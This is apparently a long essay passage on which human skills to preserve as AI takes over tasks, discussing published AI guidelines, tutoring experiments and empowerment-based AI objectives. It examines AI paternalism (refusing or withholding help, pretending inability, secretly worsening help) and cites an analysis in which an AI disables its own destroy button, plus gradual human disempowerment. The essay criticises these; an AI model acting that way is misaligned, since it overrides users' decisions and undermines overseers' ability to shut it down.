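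Appiah counts Morse telegraphy among the benign losses, and losing the railway telegrapher's skill of reading the code by ear from a clicking instrument is still harmless. But sailors also send Morse with a flashing lamp, which takes a separate skill to read, and The National reports that trainers are now paying more attention to this because jamming can disrupt ships' communications. It would therefore have been premature to conclude that Morse code itself was obsolete.

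Operating a Linotype, a machine that cast lines of newspaper type from molten metal, is a clearer case of a skill that could be let go. It took deft hands and knowledge of an unusual keyboard. Computers now set type faster, and a newspaper whose system broke down could use another computer. Editors still check spelling and layout, so no important competence was lost, and a few enthusiasts keep old Linotypes running. The change did threaten the operators' livelihoods, so in a 1974 contract New York's printers' union accepted automated typesetting in return for lifetime job guarantees for many of its members.

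### When losing a skill opens a job

Some losses of skill let more people do a job. Automation did this in Appiah's Boston bakery, where it also lowered the pay, and satellite navigation has had a similar effect on driving in London. The city's black-cab drivers must pass a test called the Knowledge, which covers about 25,000 streets and usually takes three or four years of study. Minicab drivers, whom passengers book in advance, don't have to take the test and can follow directions on a phone, so people who could never afford years of unpaid study can now drive for a living.

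Learning the Knowledge also changes the brain. Woollett and Maguire (2011) scanned 79 trainees at the start of their studies and again after they had qualified or failed. The 39 who qualified had gained grey matter at the back of the hippocampus, while those who failed, and a group who never trained, had not. Because the study measured the same people before and after, it is better evidence that learning routes affects the brain than the GPS studies are. But the qualified drivers were no better at memory in general and did worse at recalling a complicated drawing. New drivers who skip the Knowledge therefore miss an impressive but rather narrow ability.

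The loss looks rightful for them and for their passengers. Drivers who had spent years learning the streets have more to complain about, since competitors can now do much of their work without that effort. London still allows only black cabs to pick up passengers who hail them in the street, which protects part of the older drivers' income and gives some newcomers a reason to keep learning the streets.

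## Who is entitled to decide

The conditions for letting a skill go don't specify who judges whether a skill meets them. London's black-cab drivers, its minicab drivers and their passengers would probably disagree about whether the Knowledge does. An AI deciding how much to do for people has to follow somebody's answer, and it has four main options. It could do what people ask for at the time, or what they would approve of after informed and careful thought, which philosophers call reflective endorsement. It could carry out what a group such as a hospital, a profession or a country decides together. Or it could act on its own view of a good life.

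These authorities can conflict in ordinary cases. Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an AI to do her accounts every month. If the AI follows her request, it does them. If it follows what she would endorse on reflection, it might conclude that she wants to stay able to read a balance sheet so that she can tell if the shop is failing. Her country might require anyone who signs a tax return to understand it. And an AI with firm ideas about a good life might decide that shopkeepers should understand their own accounts, and give her a textbook instead of doing the work.

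### Requests, reflection and the AI's own view

If the AI relies on the shop owner's request, both of them can point to what she asked for, and the AI needs no theory of her character. But she can ask for finished accounts without saying whether she wants to remain able to produce them herself. If the AI takes her silence to mean that she doesn't mind losing the skill, it is still making an assumption about her.

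Reflective endorsement fills this gap with the person's own values, which makes it the most attractive of the four for decisions about one's own life. But the AI usually has to predict what the person would endorse. Suppose 100 people ask an AI for a piece of code, and 20 of them would, on reflection, prefer a lesson in how to write it. If the AI classifies 80% of each group correctly, it picks out 16 of the 20 who would prefer a lesson, but also 16 of the 80 who wouldn't. If it gives lessons to all 32, it makes 20 mistakes, because 16 people get a lesson they don't want and four get code instead of the lesson they would have preferred. It would also make 20 mistakes if it gave everyone code. If it asked the 32 what they wanted, and they thought before answering, it would make only four.

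The AI would also seldom find out whether it had predicted correctly, because most people never do the thinking in question. It is unclear how much thinking the AI should imagine. The shop owner might want to keep up her accounting after ten minutes of thought, but not after a year of studying business. The more the AI idealizes her reflection, the less she would recognize the predicted opinion as hers, and at some point the prediction is only the AI's own view attributed to her.

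An AI would not gain the authority to decide just by having a wise view and being open about following it, as Estlund's point about the doctor and the diet shows. Scale is also a problem, because a parent with odd ideas about what matters affects one family, while an AI with millions of users would press the same ideas on all of them. If it slightly favoured music over mathematics, the next generation could have many more musicians and far fewer mathematicians, although no person had chosen this.

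### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Two AI companies have published detailed answers. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a long description of the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, which the company also uses in training. That description, *Claude's Constitution*, tells Claude to consider what a person wants right now, the aims behind the request, the person's right to decide matters within their own life, and their long-term flourishing. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can say so, but it should then try to fix the bug the user's way.

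Anthropic considers reliance on AI acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, for instance, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

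The example is convincing for one piece of code but less so for the thousandth, because someone who would gladly skip any single lesson may still be dismayed to find they can no longer read the programs they are responsible for. An AI applying the test would therefore have to find out what the person thinks of the whole pattern, perhaps by telling them once a year which kinds of work they have stopped doing themselves.

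The clause about people's interest could also refer either to what people themselves care about or to what is good for them whatever they think. On the second reading, Claude would again be relying on its own view of a good life. Anthropic tries to prevent this by describing paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful, and by telling Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life instead of imposing its own notion of the good. It also warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. But that wisdom includes supporting a person's growth, and it doesn't settle how hard Claude should push them to grow. Anthropic concedes that it is difficult to decide how much latitude to give users.

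OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version organized around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

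How much this protects people's skills depends on what "act for themselves" means. A model that does the shop owner's accounts well strengthens her agency if the phrase means getting done what she has decided on, but may weaken it if the phrase means being able to do things without the model. "Understand" and "choose" are a firmer basis for protecting skills, because she can't choose well between two suppliers without understanding what each would cost her.

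The Spec is clearer about reflection. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the new passages at length on the blog thezvi, reports that OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and it may raise these points, for example by suggesting that the user might regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes another of the Spec's examples, in which a model compares job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows that it is doing so and lets them correct it.

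Both companies make reflection central, but Anthropic asks Claude to estimate its result, while OpenAI wants users to do the reflecting. OpenAI's rule seems better whenever asking takes little effort, for the reason given in the coding example. The difference may be small in practice, because a model following the Spec still has to predict who would benefit from a question, and Anthropic also tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

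These models follow instructions from businesses as well as users. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what the model does for users, and Claude should generally comply if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. Newsroom America describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where developers direct their applications within the company's limits and users direct the model within the developers' limits. A tutoring company could therefore have a model give only hints, and an employer could have it produce finished work as fast as possible. These businesses hold much of the practical power over people's skills, and a user may not know what instructions a business has given.

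Neither document reliably describes what models do now. Anthropic says Claude may not always live up to its ideals, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports a similar admission from OpenAI.

### Approval after the loss

Six years later, the shop owner has forgotten how to read a balance sheet and is content. If the AI asks whether she approves of the arrangement, she says yes. Even if she thinks carefully before answering, her approval proves little, because losing the skill has affected the judgement she uses to assess the loss.

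Someone who has handed over her accounts may no longer know what she is missing. When she did them herself, she noticed things she wasn't looking for, such as a supplier whose prices rose every spring, but now she reads a summary. MacIntyre's claim that only people with experience of an activity can judge its internal goods applies to her almost as much as to someone who never learned to do accounts.

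Her wishes may also have changed to fit her situation, like those of the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. They often spare people from longing for something they can't have, but they are poor evidence that it wasn't worth having.

She may not feel any loss of control either. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that dealing with very capable AI could reduce people's power to affect the world without making them feel less in control. This argument about future systems is not a measurement, but it fits the research in which people who relied more on AI caught fewer of its errors and stayed just as confident.

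Some preferences deserve weight even though a change has shaped them. A woman whose parents made her learn the piano as a girl may be glad of it at thirty. Her gratitude counts, even though the lessons changed her tastes, because she remembers not being able to play and can compare. Someone who has lost a skill is less able to compare, because the memory of having it fades along with the skill, and someone who never acquired it has no such memory. Approval is better evidence when it comes from people who have known both conditions, which is roughly the test John Stuart Mill proposed for comparing pleasures.

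Asking people before they lose the skill helps, but they aren't neutral then either. The Linotype operators knew their machines better than anyone, but they also had jobs to protect. It would be more informative to have some people who have dropped a skill take it up again for a few months, and then ask them. If most of them gladly dropped it a second time, the contentment of those who never resumed it would mean more. The trial would have to start while people could still relearn the skill and last long enough for them to get reasonably good again, because a few weeks of clumsy relearning might show them only the tedium.

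This problem casts doubt on one of OpenAI's rules when it is applied to skills. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model asks one question and places the order if they confirm. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it doesn't ask. The later instruction takes precedence. This is reasonable for desserts, because the user knows as much about them as when they gave the first instruction. But a shop owner who asks at 40 to stay in practice at accounting may understand its value better then than she will at 46.

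Mowshowitz would let people bind themselves more tightly, at least by making an earlier rule inconvenient to undo. For skills, that seems right, within limits. The owner could ask the AI to leave the March accounts to her every year, and to wait a week before accepting any change to this rule, so that she has time to reread her reasons. A rule she could never undo would be a mistake, because a choice she made at 40 would still bind her at 60, when she might be ill or have sold the shop.

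### When everyone can drop a skill that someone must keep

Even a perfect prediction of what each person would endorse can leave a society without a skill it needs. For example, an AI might operate the floodgates in a town of 1,000 people, with a 1% chance each year that a flood comes while the AI is down. If nobody can work the gates by hand, the flood does $1,000 of damage to each resident. Five trained people could prevent all of it, and staying in practice would take each of them time worth $500 a year.

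A resident who thinks only of their own losses will give up the skill, because practice costs $500 and saves that resident at most $10 a year on average. Better information and longer reflection would not change that decision. Yet for the town, $2,500 of practice would prevent $10,000 of expected damage. Generous residents might not solve the problem either, because each might assume that five others had already trained.

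The town would do better to ask residents instead whether each would pay $2.50 a year to employ five people who keep the skill. Since this saves each resident $10, they have good reason to agree. So reflective endorsement still works when people apply it to a shared arrangement rather than to their own practice. But no resident can set up the arrangement alone, so decisions about reserve skills belong partly to groups. An AI could help by warning the town when too few people can work the gates, which residents might not notice until the flood.

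The gradual disempowerment argument, which Duvenaud helped develop, extends this pattern to a whole society. Companies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, those institutions need people less. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, and anyone who holds back may lose out to a competitor who doesn't. People could end up with very little influence over the institutions they live under, even if no AI seizes power and nobody intends the result.

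A reserve of skill needs only a few competent people, such as five who can operate the floodgates, but a group that small would not preserve popular influence, which has depended on institutions needing very large numbers of people. Each person deciding whether to keep up a skill can reasonably ignore their own tiny contribution to that influence.

Keeping everyone skilled might not prevent this loss of influence either. An accountant who stays skilled still has no bargaining power if an AI does better work for very little money. Workers had influence because others needed their skills, and practicing those skills can't restore that need. The risk of losing influence is therefore a weak reason to preserve the skills of particular occupations. It is a better reason to preserve people's capacities to organize, vote and object, along with the legal rights that make these effective. It is also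 a reason for societies to decide early what to preserve, while the people who stand to lose influence still have some.

As a rough rule, the people who would bear the loss of a skill should have a say in whether it is preserved. A hospital should not decide alone whether anyone should still be able to plan radiotherapy by hand, because patients would suffer in an outage and neighbouring hospitals might have to take them in. A majority's say also has limits. A town may tax its residents to pay five volunteers to keep up a skill, but it would need a much stronger reason to make an unwilling resident train. Such reasons do exist, since many countries compel citizens to serve on juries, but jury service usually lasts days or weeks, whereas keeping up a skill can take years.

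### Where the comparison with a parent fails

Russell compares a helpful machine to a parent who stops tying a child's shoelaces, which makes withholding help look kind. Withholding help from an adult for their own good and against their wishes is usually paternalism. Parents may treat small children this way because the children can't yet judge for themselves and will take over when they grow up. A 50-year-old shop owner can already judge for herself, and an AI that withholds help from her is not preparing her for a later age when it will let her choose.

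Adults can also switch to another AI if one refuses to help. A shop owner whose AI won't do her accounts can use one that will, and it may serve her interests less well. A refusal is therefore likely to preserve her skill only if she has no alternative, because every available system refuses or because she can't afford to switch, and that is when a refusal is hardest to justify.

Refusing to help someone doesn't always wrong them. A friend who declines to write a best man's speech doesn't wrong him. But withholding help does wrong an adult who has a claim to it or no reasonable substitute, such as a person with arthritis who asks a care robot to tie their shoelaces. An AI also wrongs people if it pretends that it can't do a task, because they then have nothing to object to and no reason to look elsewhere. It also wrongs them if it overrides a considered decision about their own lives. If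 the shop owner has heard the case for learning accounting and said no, the AI should do the accounts and stop suggesting that they learn.

Whether it is paternalistic to make people practise a skill depends largely on whom the skill protects. An airline that makes its pilots fly part of a route by hand is not being paternalistic, because the passengers need the pilots to have the skill. The same holds for a hospital that makes doctors do some colonoscopies without AI, provided it doesn't put those patients at greater risk. Pilots and doctors also accept such duties when they take the job. So the usual reasons for preserving reserve and oversight skills are mostly not paternalistic. The objection applies fully when people are made to practise for their own good, which is often the reason for preserving skills with intrinsic value and partly the reason for preserving those needed for self-government.

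### Alternatives to refusal

If an AI wants people to keep a skill for their own good, it can do what they ask and tell them what they may be losing, which is gentler than refusing. The warning must be no more certain than the evidence. For example, an AI couldn't honestly tell a driver that GPS will damage their memory. A warning leaves the choice with the user, though people soon stop reading one they see every day.

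Defaults have more effect and are easier to abuse. If a model showed a hint first, with the full answer one tap away, many people would stop at the hint. This seems acceptable if they know that the default exists and can easily change it. The default need not be the same for everyone, since a hint may suit someone taking a plumbing course but not someone whose kitchen is flooding.

Under a prior commitment, the AI declines to do the March accounts because the owner earlier told it to, so it needs no view about what is good for her. From outside, this can look like refusal, since she has to do the accounts herself. The main risk is that the AI keeps following the instruction after her reasons for it no longer apply. Letting her cancel the instruction after a waiting period removes most of that risk.

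Paid public roles, like the five at the floodgates, put no pressure on anyone else. They suit skills that a few people can keep for everyone, but the shop owner can't pay a neighbour to know what she wants from her life. These roles can also fail if the pay attracts people who pass the yearly test and do little else, so the town would want to watch them operate the gates.

None of these would lead an AI to leave an adult's shoelaces untied, unless the adult had asked it to.

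### Help by default also shapes people

One view is that an AI would take control away from people by choosing their competences for them, even if it chose well, because its choice would determine what they could later understand, check and refuse. Suppose an AI encouraged cookery, chess and gardening, and let people forget how to read a contract or question a budget, perhaps only because it found that they enjoyed these skills less. They might be happy and accomplished, but they would be less able to correct the AI, including its choice of skills, even if it never intended this. Even a well-meaning AI has a conflict of interest when it selects the competences of the people who are supposed to supervise it.

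The reply is that an AI can't avoid influencing what people are able to do. Even if it does everything people ask, it will change their competences, and its developers can foresee some of the changes. Similarly, wherever an architect puts the stairs and the lift, the plan will affect how much people climb, and a building with only a lift doesn't let the residents decide.

The reply is correct, but some kinds of influence are more acceptable than others. An architect can put the stairs where people see them, lock the lift, or falsely claim that the lift is broken. People can ignore the stairs if they like. They can object if the lift is locked, but not if they believe it is broken. If influence on competence is unavoidable, it should at least be of a kind that people can see, dispute and undo. That rules out an AI that secretly makes its help worse to keep people in practice, however good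 its reasons.

It also means that somebody other than the AI should set the defaults. For now AI companies set many of them, and their interests don't always match their users', since a company that sells help can earn more from people who can't manage without it. Two companies have written rules that counter this incentive, though they can also change them. Anthropic tells Claude not to foster excessive reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Clubic reports that OpenAI forbids its model to push a paid subscription on users who say they are short of money and need only coding advice and help with their emails.

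OpenAI has taken some steps to involve the public. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that more people can understand and help shape. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their views with an earlier version of the Spec. Respondents largely agreed with it, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't.

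A survey like this could show whether people would rather get hints or answers first. It would be more informative if it included people who had recently worked without AI, since those who have depended on it for years may approve of whatever they are used to. But deciding how many people should be able to work a town's floodgates, and paying them, requires a body that can raise money and that residents can vote out if the gates don't open.

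## Combining the grounds into one decision

Even a body that residents can vote out has to spend its money on some skills and not others. The town that pays five people to work its floodgates might also want doctors who can read scans without AI, teenagers who can judge a contract, and a few people who can still build a wooden boat. Each of these skills has a different ground for preserving it, and it isn't obvious how much boat-building the town should give up for better-prepared doctors. The town should first check whether it has to choose, because some kinds of AI help leave people's skills intact.

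### Help that costs no skill

Some of the best evidence comes from a field experiment in mathematics lessons with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). The pupils came from about fifty classes at a Turkish school and had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

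Pupils who practised with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils who had no AI. Those who used a tutoring version, which gave hints but held back the answers, did 127% better. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version largely removed this harm, and KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils who had used that version matched the exam scores of those who had practised alone. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, reports that pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

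Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar loss in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. They ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 participants. Some participants could use GPT-5 for most of the session and then had to solve the last three problems without it. In the first experiment, on fractions, they solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for participants who had worked alone throughout. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed weak participants from the unaided group, while equally weak participants in the other group could meet the threshold with GPT-5's help. The second experiment instead tested everyone beforehand, and the gap was smaller, at 71% compared with 77%. In the third, on reading comprehension, the scores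 were 76% and 89%.

In the first and third experiments, people who had used the AI were also more likely to skip problems. Nobody earned more for right answers, so some may have seen less point in making the effort without the AI's help. If so, they lost patience more than skill. The tests came right after people lost access to the AI, so the experiments don't show whether either loss lasts.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, close to the 77% for people who never had AI. This fits the Turkish results and those of Shen and Tamkin's programmers, but participants chose how to use the assistant. The few who had the AI and ignored it solved 89%, although they had worked alone, as had the people who never had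 it. The AI can hardly explain that gap, so people who ask for hints may also differ in other ways from people who ask for answers.

Where hints work this well, people can get help and keep the skill. But most people in the experiment took the answers, and hints take time. The person in the earlier example has ten hours a week for practice and a hundred skills that each need an hour. If hints cut the hour to 40 minutes, this person can maintain 15 skills instead of ten, but will still lose the other 85.

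### Putting everything on one scale

The simplest way to choose is to estimate what each skill is worth on every ground, add the results and subtract the cost of practice. The insurance formula already does this for recovery, and a similar formula does it for oversight. If the town can also put figures on self-government and intrinsic value, it can fund skills until the hours run out, starting with those that give the most value per hour.

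This method counts the full value of a skill that is fairly useful in several ways. Suppose first aid is worth 3 as a reserve, 3 for judging medical advice and 2 for its own sake, while amateur radio is worth 6 as a reserve and nothing otherwise. If both take the same amount of practice, a town looking only for its best reserve skill would choose amateur radio, but first aid is worth more in total.

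An economist can estimate the cost of a week without rail freight, but nobody has a comparable way to value a person's ability to refuse medical treatment, and the plan may depend on that value. If the town sets it at 5, it would choose two enjoyable crafts worth 3 each that together take the same hours to maintain. If it sets the value at 7, it would preserve the ability to refuse treatment instead. A series of such calculations, each of which looked reasonable, could leave people skilled at crafts but unable to object to anything.

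Adding up separate scores also fails when skills can substitute for one another. A town that scores them one at a time could drop them all, because each seems dispensable while the others remain. The town has to score whole sets of skills instead. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten skills from a hundred, so the town would probably need an AI to search them, and someone other than the AI would have to supply the values.

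### A protected minimum

The town could instead refuse to trade away some competences. It would first make sure that everyone can adequately set goals, ask for reasons, and contest or refuse what an AI does for them. It would then allocate the remaining hours by expected value.

People need these capacities to correct mistakes in the rest of the plan, which is a good reason to put them first. Residents who can still question a budget will eventually complain if the town overvalues pottery. But if the town undervalues the ability to question a budget, fewer people each year will be able to notice the mistake.

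But strict priority can lead to absurd choices. If self-government came first without limit, the town would have to choose a tiny improvement in people's grasp of the appeals process over a hospital that could survive an outage. Giving self-government priority only up to an adequate level avoids this, but somebody has to decide what is adequate. A level that most people can maintain in an hour a week leaves nine of their ten hours for everything else, while one that takes nine hours leaves only one.

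It is also hard to keep the list short. People need clean water to survive and use their judgement, so the minimum should probably include a few basic reserve skills, such as treating water and stopping a wound from bleeding. Doctors could then make the same argument for cancer diagnosis, since a patient could die of a cancer the AI missed. Each addition has some justification, but with enough of them the town will again have to weigh every competence against every other.

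### Keeping options open

The town will often misjudge what a skill is worth, whatever method it uses, and some mistakes will be easier to undo than others. Keeping a useless skill for a year wastes a year's practice, but if the last person with a useful skill dies without teaching it to anyone, the town may never get it back. So the town might give extra weight to choices it can reverse.

Economists worked out a version of this idea for wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that when development can't be undone and the land's worth is still uncertain, the chance to learn more strengthens the case for waiting. The OECD describes the extra value of waiting as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

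The same reasoning applies to skills. In an invented example, keeping a skill in practice takes 2 units of resources now and 5 later. The skill has a 20% chance of being worth 20 units and is otherwise worth nothing. People will learn which before they have to spend the 5, but if they drop the skill now, they can't get it back.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the skill now | no cost, no benefit | 0 |
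| Commit now to keep it throughout | −2 − 5 + 0.2 × 20 | −3 |
| Keep it now and decide later | −2 + 0.2 × (20 − 5) | +1 |

Paying 2 to keep the skill for now and decide later is better than either keeping it for good or dropping it. Someone who overlooked this option would drop the skill. Keeping it for now is better than keeping it for good by 4, because in 80% of cases people who wait find that the skill is worthless and save the 5.

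Postponing is worthwhile only if the skill would be hard to recover and, with these numbers, has more than about a 13% chance of proving valuable. If people who dropped the skill could relearn it later for 4 units, on top of the later 5, dropping it now would have an expected value of 0.2 × (20 − 5 − 4), or 2.2, which is better than keeping it in practice. Keeping it in practice is better only if relearning would take more than 10 units.

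Waiting is also pointless if people will learn nothing from it. A town that paid 2 a year for evidence that never came would, after ten years, have spent as much as the skill could ever be worth. It should decide in advance when to make the decision and what evidence would change its mind. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. This assumption often fails for skills. For example, a hospital may find out how much it needs manual planning only when some of its staff stop doing it. The hospital could let one department stop while another stays in practice, to learn this without losing the skill.

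The OECD points out that costs can be irreversible too, as when a business buys equipment that has only one use. A teenager who spends three years practising a skill that turns out to be worthless can't get those years back either, so preserving a skill just in case isn't always the cautious choice.

The +1 in the example is an expected value, so keeping options open is compatible with putting everything on one scale, as long as the calculation includes the chance to decide later. It becomes an alternative method only when people can't estimate what the options are worth and try to keep as many as possible. Several research groups have tried to design AI systems that would do roughly that.

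### Rewarding an AI for preserving people's options

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, an early example from 2023, argues that an AI built only to satisfy people's intentions may find it easier to simplify those intentions than to satisfy them. It therefore proposes that the AI maximize the sum of two terms, one for reward and one for agency. The agency term adds up a score for each goal open to a person, based on how far the goal serves their long-term well-being and how able they are to achieve it. A big gain on one goal could then make up for the complete loss of another, so the proposal gives less weight to any goal whose score has fallen.

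As written, the formula doesn't prevent this. Suppose a person has two goals that score 5 each, for a total of 10, and the reduced weight is 0.2. An action that raises one goal to 9 and lowers the other to 3 scores 9 + 0.2 × 3, or 9.6, so on agency alone the AI would leave things as they are. But the AI would choose an action that raises one goal to 11 and destroys the other. That action scores 11, because the reduced weight has no effect on a score of 0. Subtracting a penalty for the amount lost would work better.

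This approach requires judging how much each goal matters, which most of the later work tries to avoid. Much of that work uses a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much someone could learn about what happens next from knowing what a person does now. A person who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has three bits of empowerment, because 2³ = 8, and a person whose actions make no difference has none. An AI can try to raise this number without knowing what anyone wants.

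Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant on this principle. It writes predictable code and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to another assistant 78% of the time. This division of labour seems good for self-government, since people still make the choices. But the study didn't measure what programmers could still do without the assistant. If people learn to find faults by writing routine code, as Shen and Tamkin's results suggest, this assistant could weaken their ability to check what an AI writes.

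Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals instead of outcomes. They define a person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

The sum covers every goal g the person might have, and V(g) is the probability that they would reach it if they tried, given how the AI and other people behave. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes gets 1 + 1 = 2, or one bit. Someone who can try for any one of four outcomes, each with a one-half chance of success, gets 4 × ¼ = 1, or zero bits.

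In a small simulation, a robot that learned to maximize human power fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way so that a person could pass. It did this in all five training runs without any information about where the person wanted to go.

The robot's objective also depends on how power is distributed. In the simplest version, a person who can reliably reach X goals contributes −1/X to the total. Taking someone from two goals to one therefore lowers the total by ½. Raising another person from two goals to a million would add slightly less than ½, so no gain to that person can make up for the loss. This protects each person's last real choice, much as a protected minimum would. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also suggest using power as a constraint, so that an AI could pursue other aims as long as it did not expect to reduce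 people's long-run power.

### Why counting options is not enough

Heitzig and Potham's measure treats all goals alike. A patient who can reach 16 goals with certainty has 4 bits of power. Suppose an AI takes away one of those goals, refusing surgery, and offers 16 flavours of ice cream. The patient can now reach 31 goals, so their measured power rises to 4.95 bits.

The result also depends on how finely the goals are divided, since the patient would be back to 4 bits if all the ice cream counted as one goal. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and propose treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. But somebody still has to decide how much detail the AI's model of the world contains. A model that distinguishes flavours of ice cream but is vague about medical consent will give the same bad answer.

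Another part of their analysis, about an AI that can disable both its pause button and its destroy button, shows why this matters for self-government. In most cases the AI disables only the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. The ability to get rid of the AI counts as only one more option, but people who want to govern themselves might reasonably value it above most of the others.

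A more basic defect of the measure for preserving skills is that V(g) includes the AI's help, so a person who can do nothing alone but can ask the AI for anything counts as having a great deal of power. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to teach people useful skills, but they describe this as an intuition. To discourage dependence, they suggest making the AI assume that it might someday stop working or turn against people.

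How much practice this would protect depends on an easily overlooked value judgement about how bad it is to have few options. Suppose a person who never practises can reach 1,000 goals with the AI and 10 without it. Someone who practises has less time for other things, and can reach 900 with the AI and 50 without it. An AI that maximized the average number of reachable goals, X, would encourage practice only if it expected to be down more than 71% of the time. One that maximized the average of −1/X would treat having few options as much worse, and would encourage practice if it expected to be down more than about 0.14% of the time, or half a day a year.

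It also matters whose options the AI counts. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that tried to maximize one user's empowerment while a bystander shared the same space. The assistant could move boxes, which could block a person's way. Depending on the condition, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the simulated environments. These were simple grids, but a hospital AI could similarly disempower trainees if it sent every difficult scan to a senior doctor who wanted to maintain their own skills.

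### Four skills compared

The three methods agree on some skills but not others. The table below assumes that the AI usually does better than people but can still fail, and that people have too little practice time to keep every skill.

| Skill | One scale | Protected minimum first | Keeping options open | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celestial navigation | Keep for navies and officers on ocean routes | Not in the minimum; keep if hours remain | Keep a few navigators who can also teach | Whether it survives when hours are very short |
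| Long division | Let adults drop it; give children a few examples | Not in the minimum, though estimation is | Let adults drop it; keep teaching children until a substitute has proved itself | How soon schools may stop |
| Reading medical images | Keep while doctors catch enough of the AI's errors | Keep enough doctors to help patients question a result | Keep training new readers, even if the AI seems better | Whether to train new readers once the AI is better (the widest disagreement) |
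| Moral judgement | Keep, unless something else scores higher | Keep for everyone, before anything else | Keep for everyone, since people need it to judge which options matter | Whether anything could outweigh it |

Celestial navigation is an easy case because so few people need it. Almost any plan can include training for a small group of navigators. The US Navy took years to restore its training, which is a reason to keep at least that many. The skill is at risk only if the protected minimum takes up all the available time.

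All of the methods would let adults forget long division, since they could relearn it from a book. The decision is harder for children. Liu and colleagues argue that people can't go on to algebra if they never master the ideas behind fraction arithmetic, even though tools can do the arithmetic for them. If the same is true of division, a child who never learns it may give up on mathematics long before anyone notices that dropping it was a mistake. Schools that want to keep options open would therefore be slower to drop it than schools that rely on their best current estimate.

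The widest disagreement is over medical images. Suppose the AI improves until doctors catch so few of its errors that keeping them in practice costs more than it saves. On a single scale, using only present values, hospitals should stop training people to read scans. But training takes years and depends on today's readers to teach it, so it could be very hard to restart. Hospitals are also likely to learn more soon, because the colonoscopy studies leave it unclear how much skill experienced doctors lose. This resembles the invented example in which paying 2 to postpone the decision was the best plan. A reasonable compromise would be a smaller training programme with a fixed review date. The protected minimum gives less guidance here. Patients can refuse treatment without being able to read a scan, but they may need a doctor who can tell them that the AI's reading is doubtful.

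All three methods would preserve moral judgement, but a single scale would do so least securely. Suppose an AI gives such good moral advice that people who follow it make fewer choices they later regret. On a single scale, the hours people spend thinking such choices through would start to look wasteful, and a large enough gain elsewhere could justify giving up that time. A protected minimum rules that out, and so does keeping options open, because people who gave up moral judgement could no longer tell which of their other options were worth keeping.

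The methods can also work together. A town could guarantee everyone a modest minimum of self-government, then choose among other skills by expected value, counting the value of being able to change its mind later. The order matters most when time is short, because with plenty of time the town could preserve both the minimum and the most valuable skills anyway.

### Who does the practising

A town could preserve the right skills and still be unfair to the people who practise them. Suppose one pupil reaches the protected minimum with two hours of practice a week and another needs six. Giving both four hours leaves the slower pupil below the minimum, while requiring both to reach it takes three times as much of the slower pupil's time. Everyone benefits when their neighbours can question a bad decision, so it seems fair for everyone to pay for extra teaching that would help the slower pupil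 get there in less time.

Liu and colleagues warn that students with fewer academic resources may be the most vulnerable to losing skills through AI, though their experiments didn't test this. Schools may be able to reduce this risk fairly cheaply, since the two chatbots in the Turkish experiment differed in their prompts, which even a poor school can copy. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of socioeconomically disadvantaged students, also suggests that an AI can help students manage their own learning if its rules stop it from supplying answers and make it focus on strategy and reflection.

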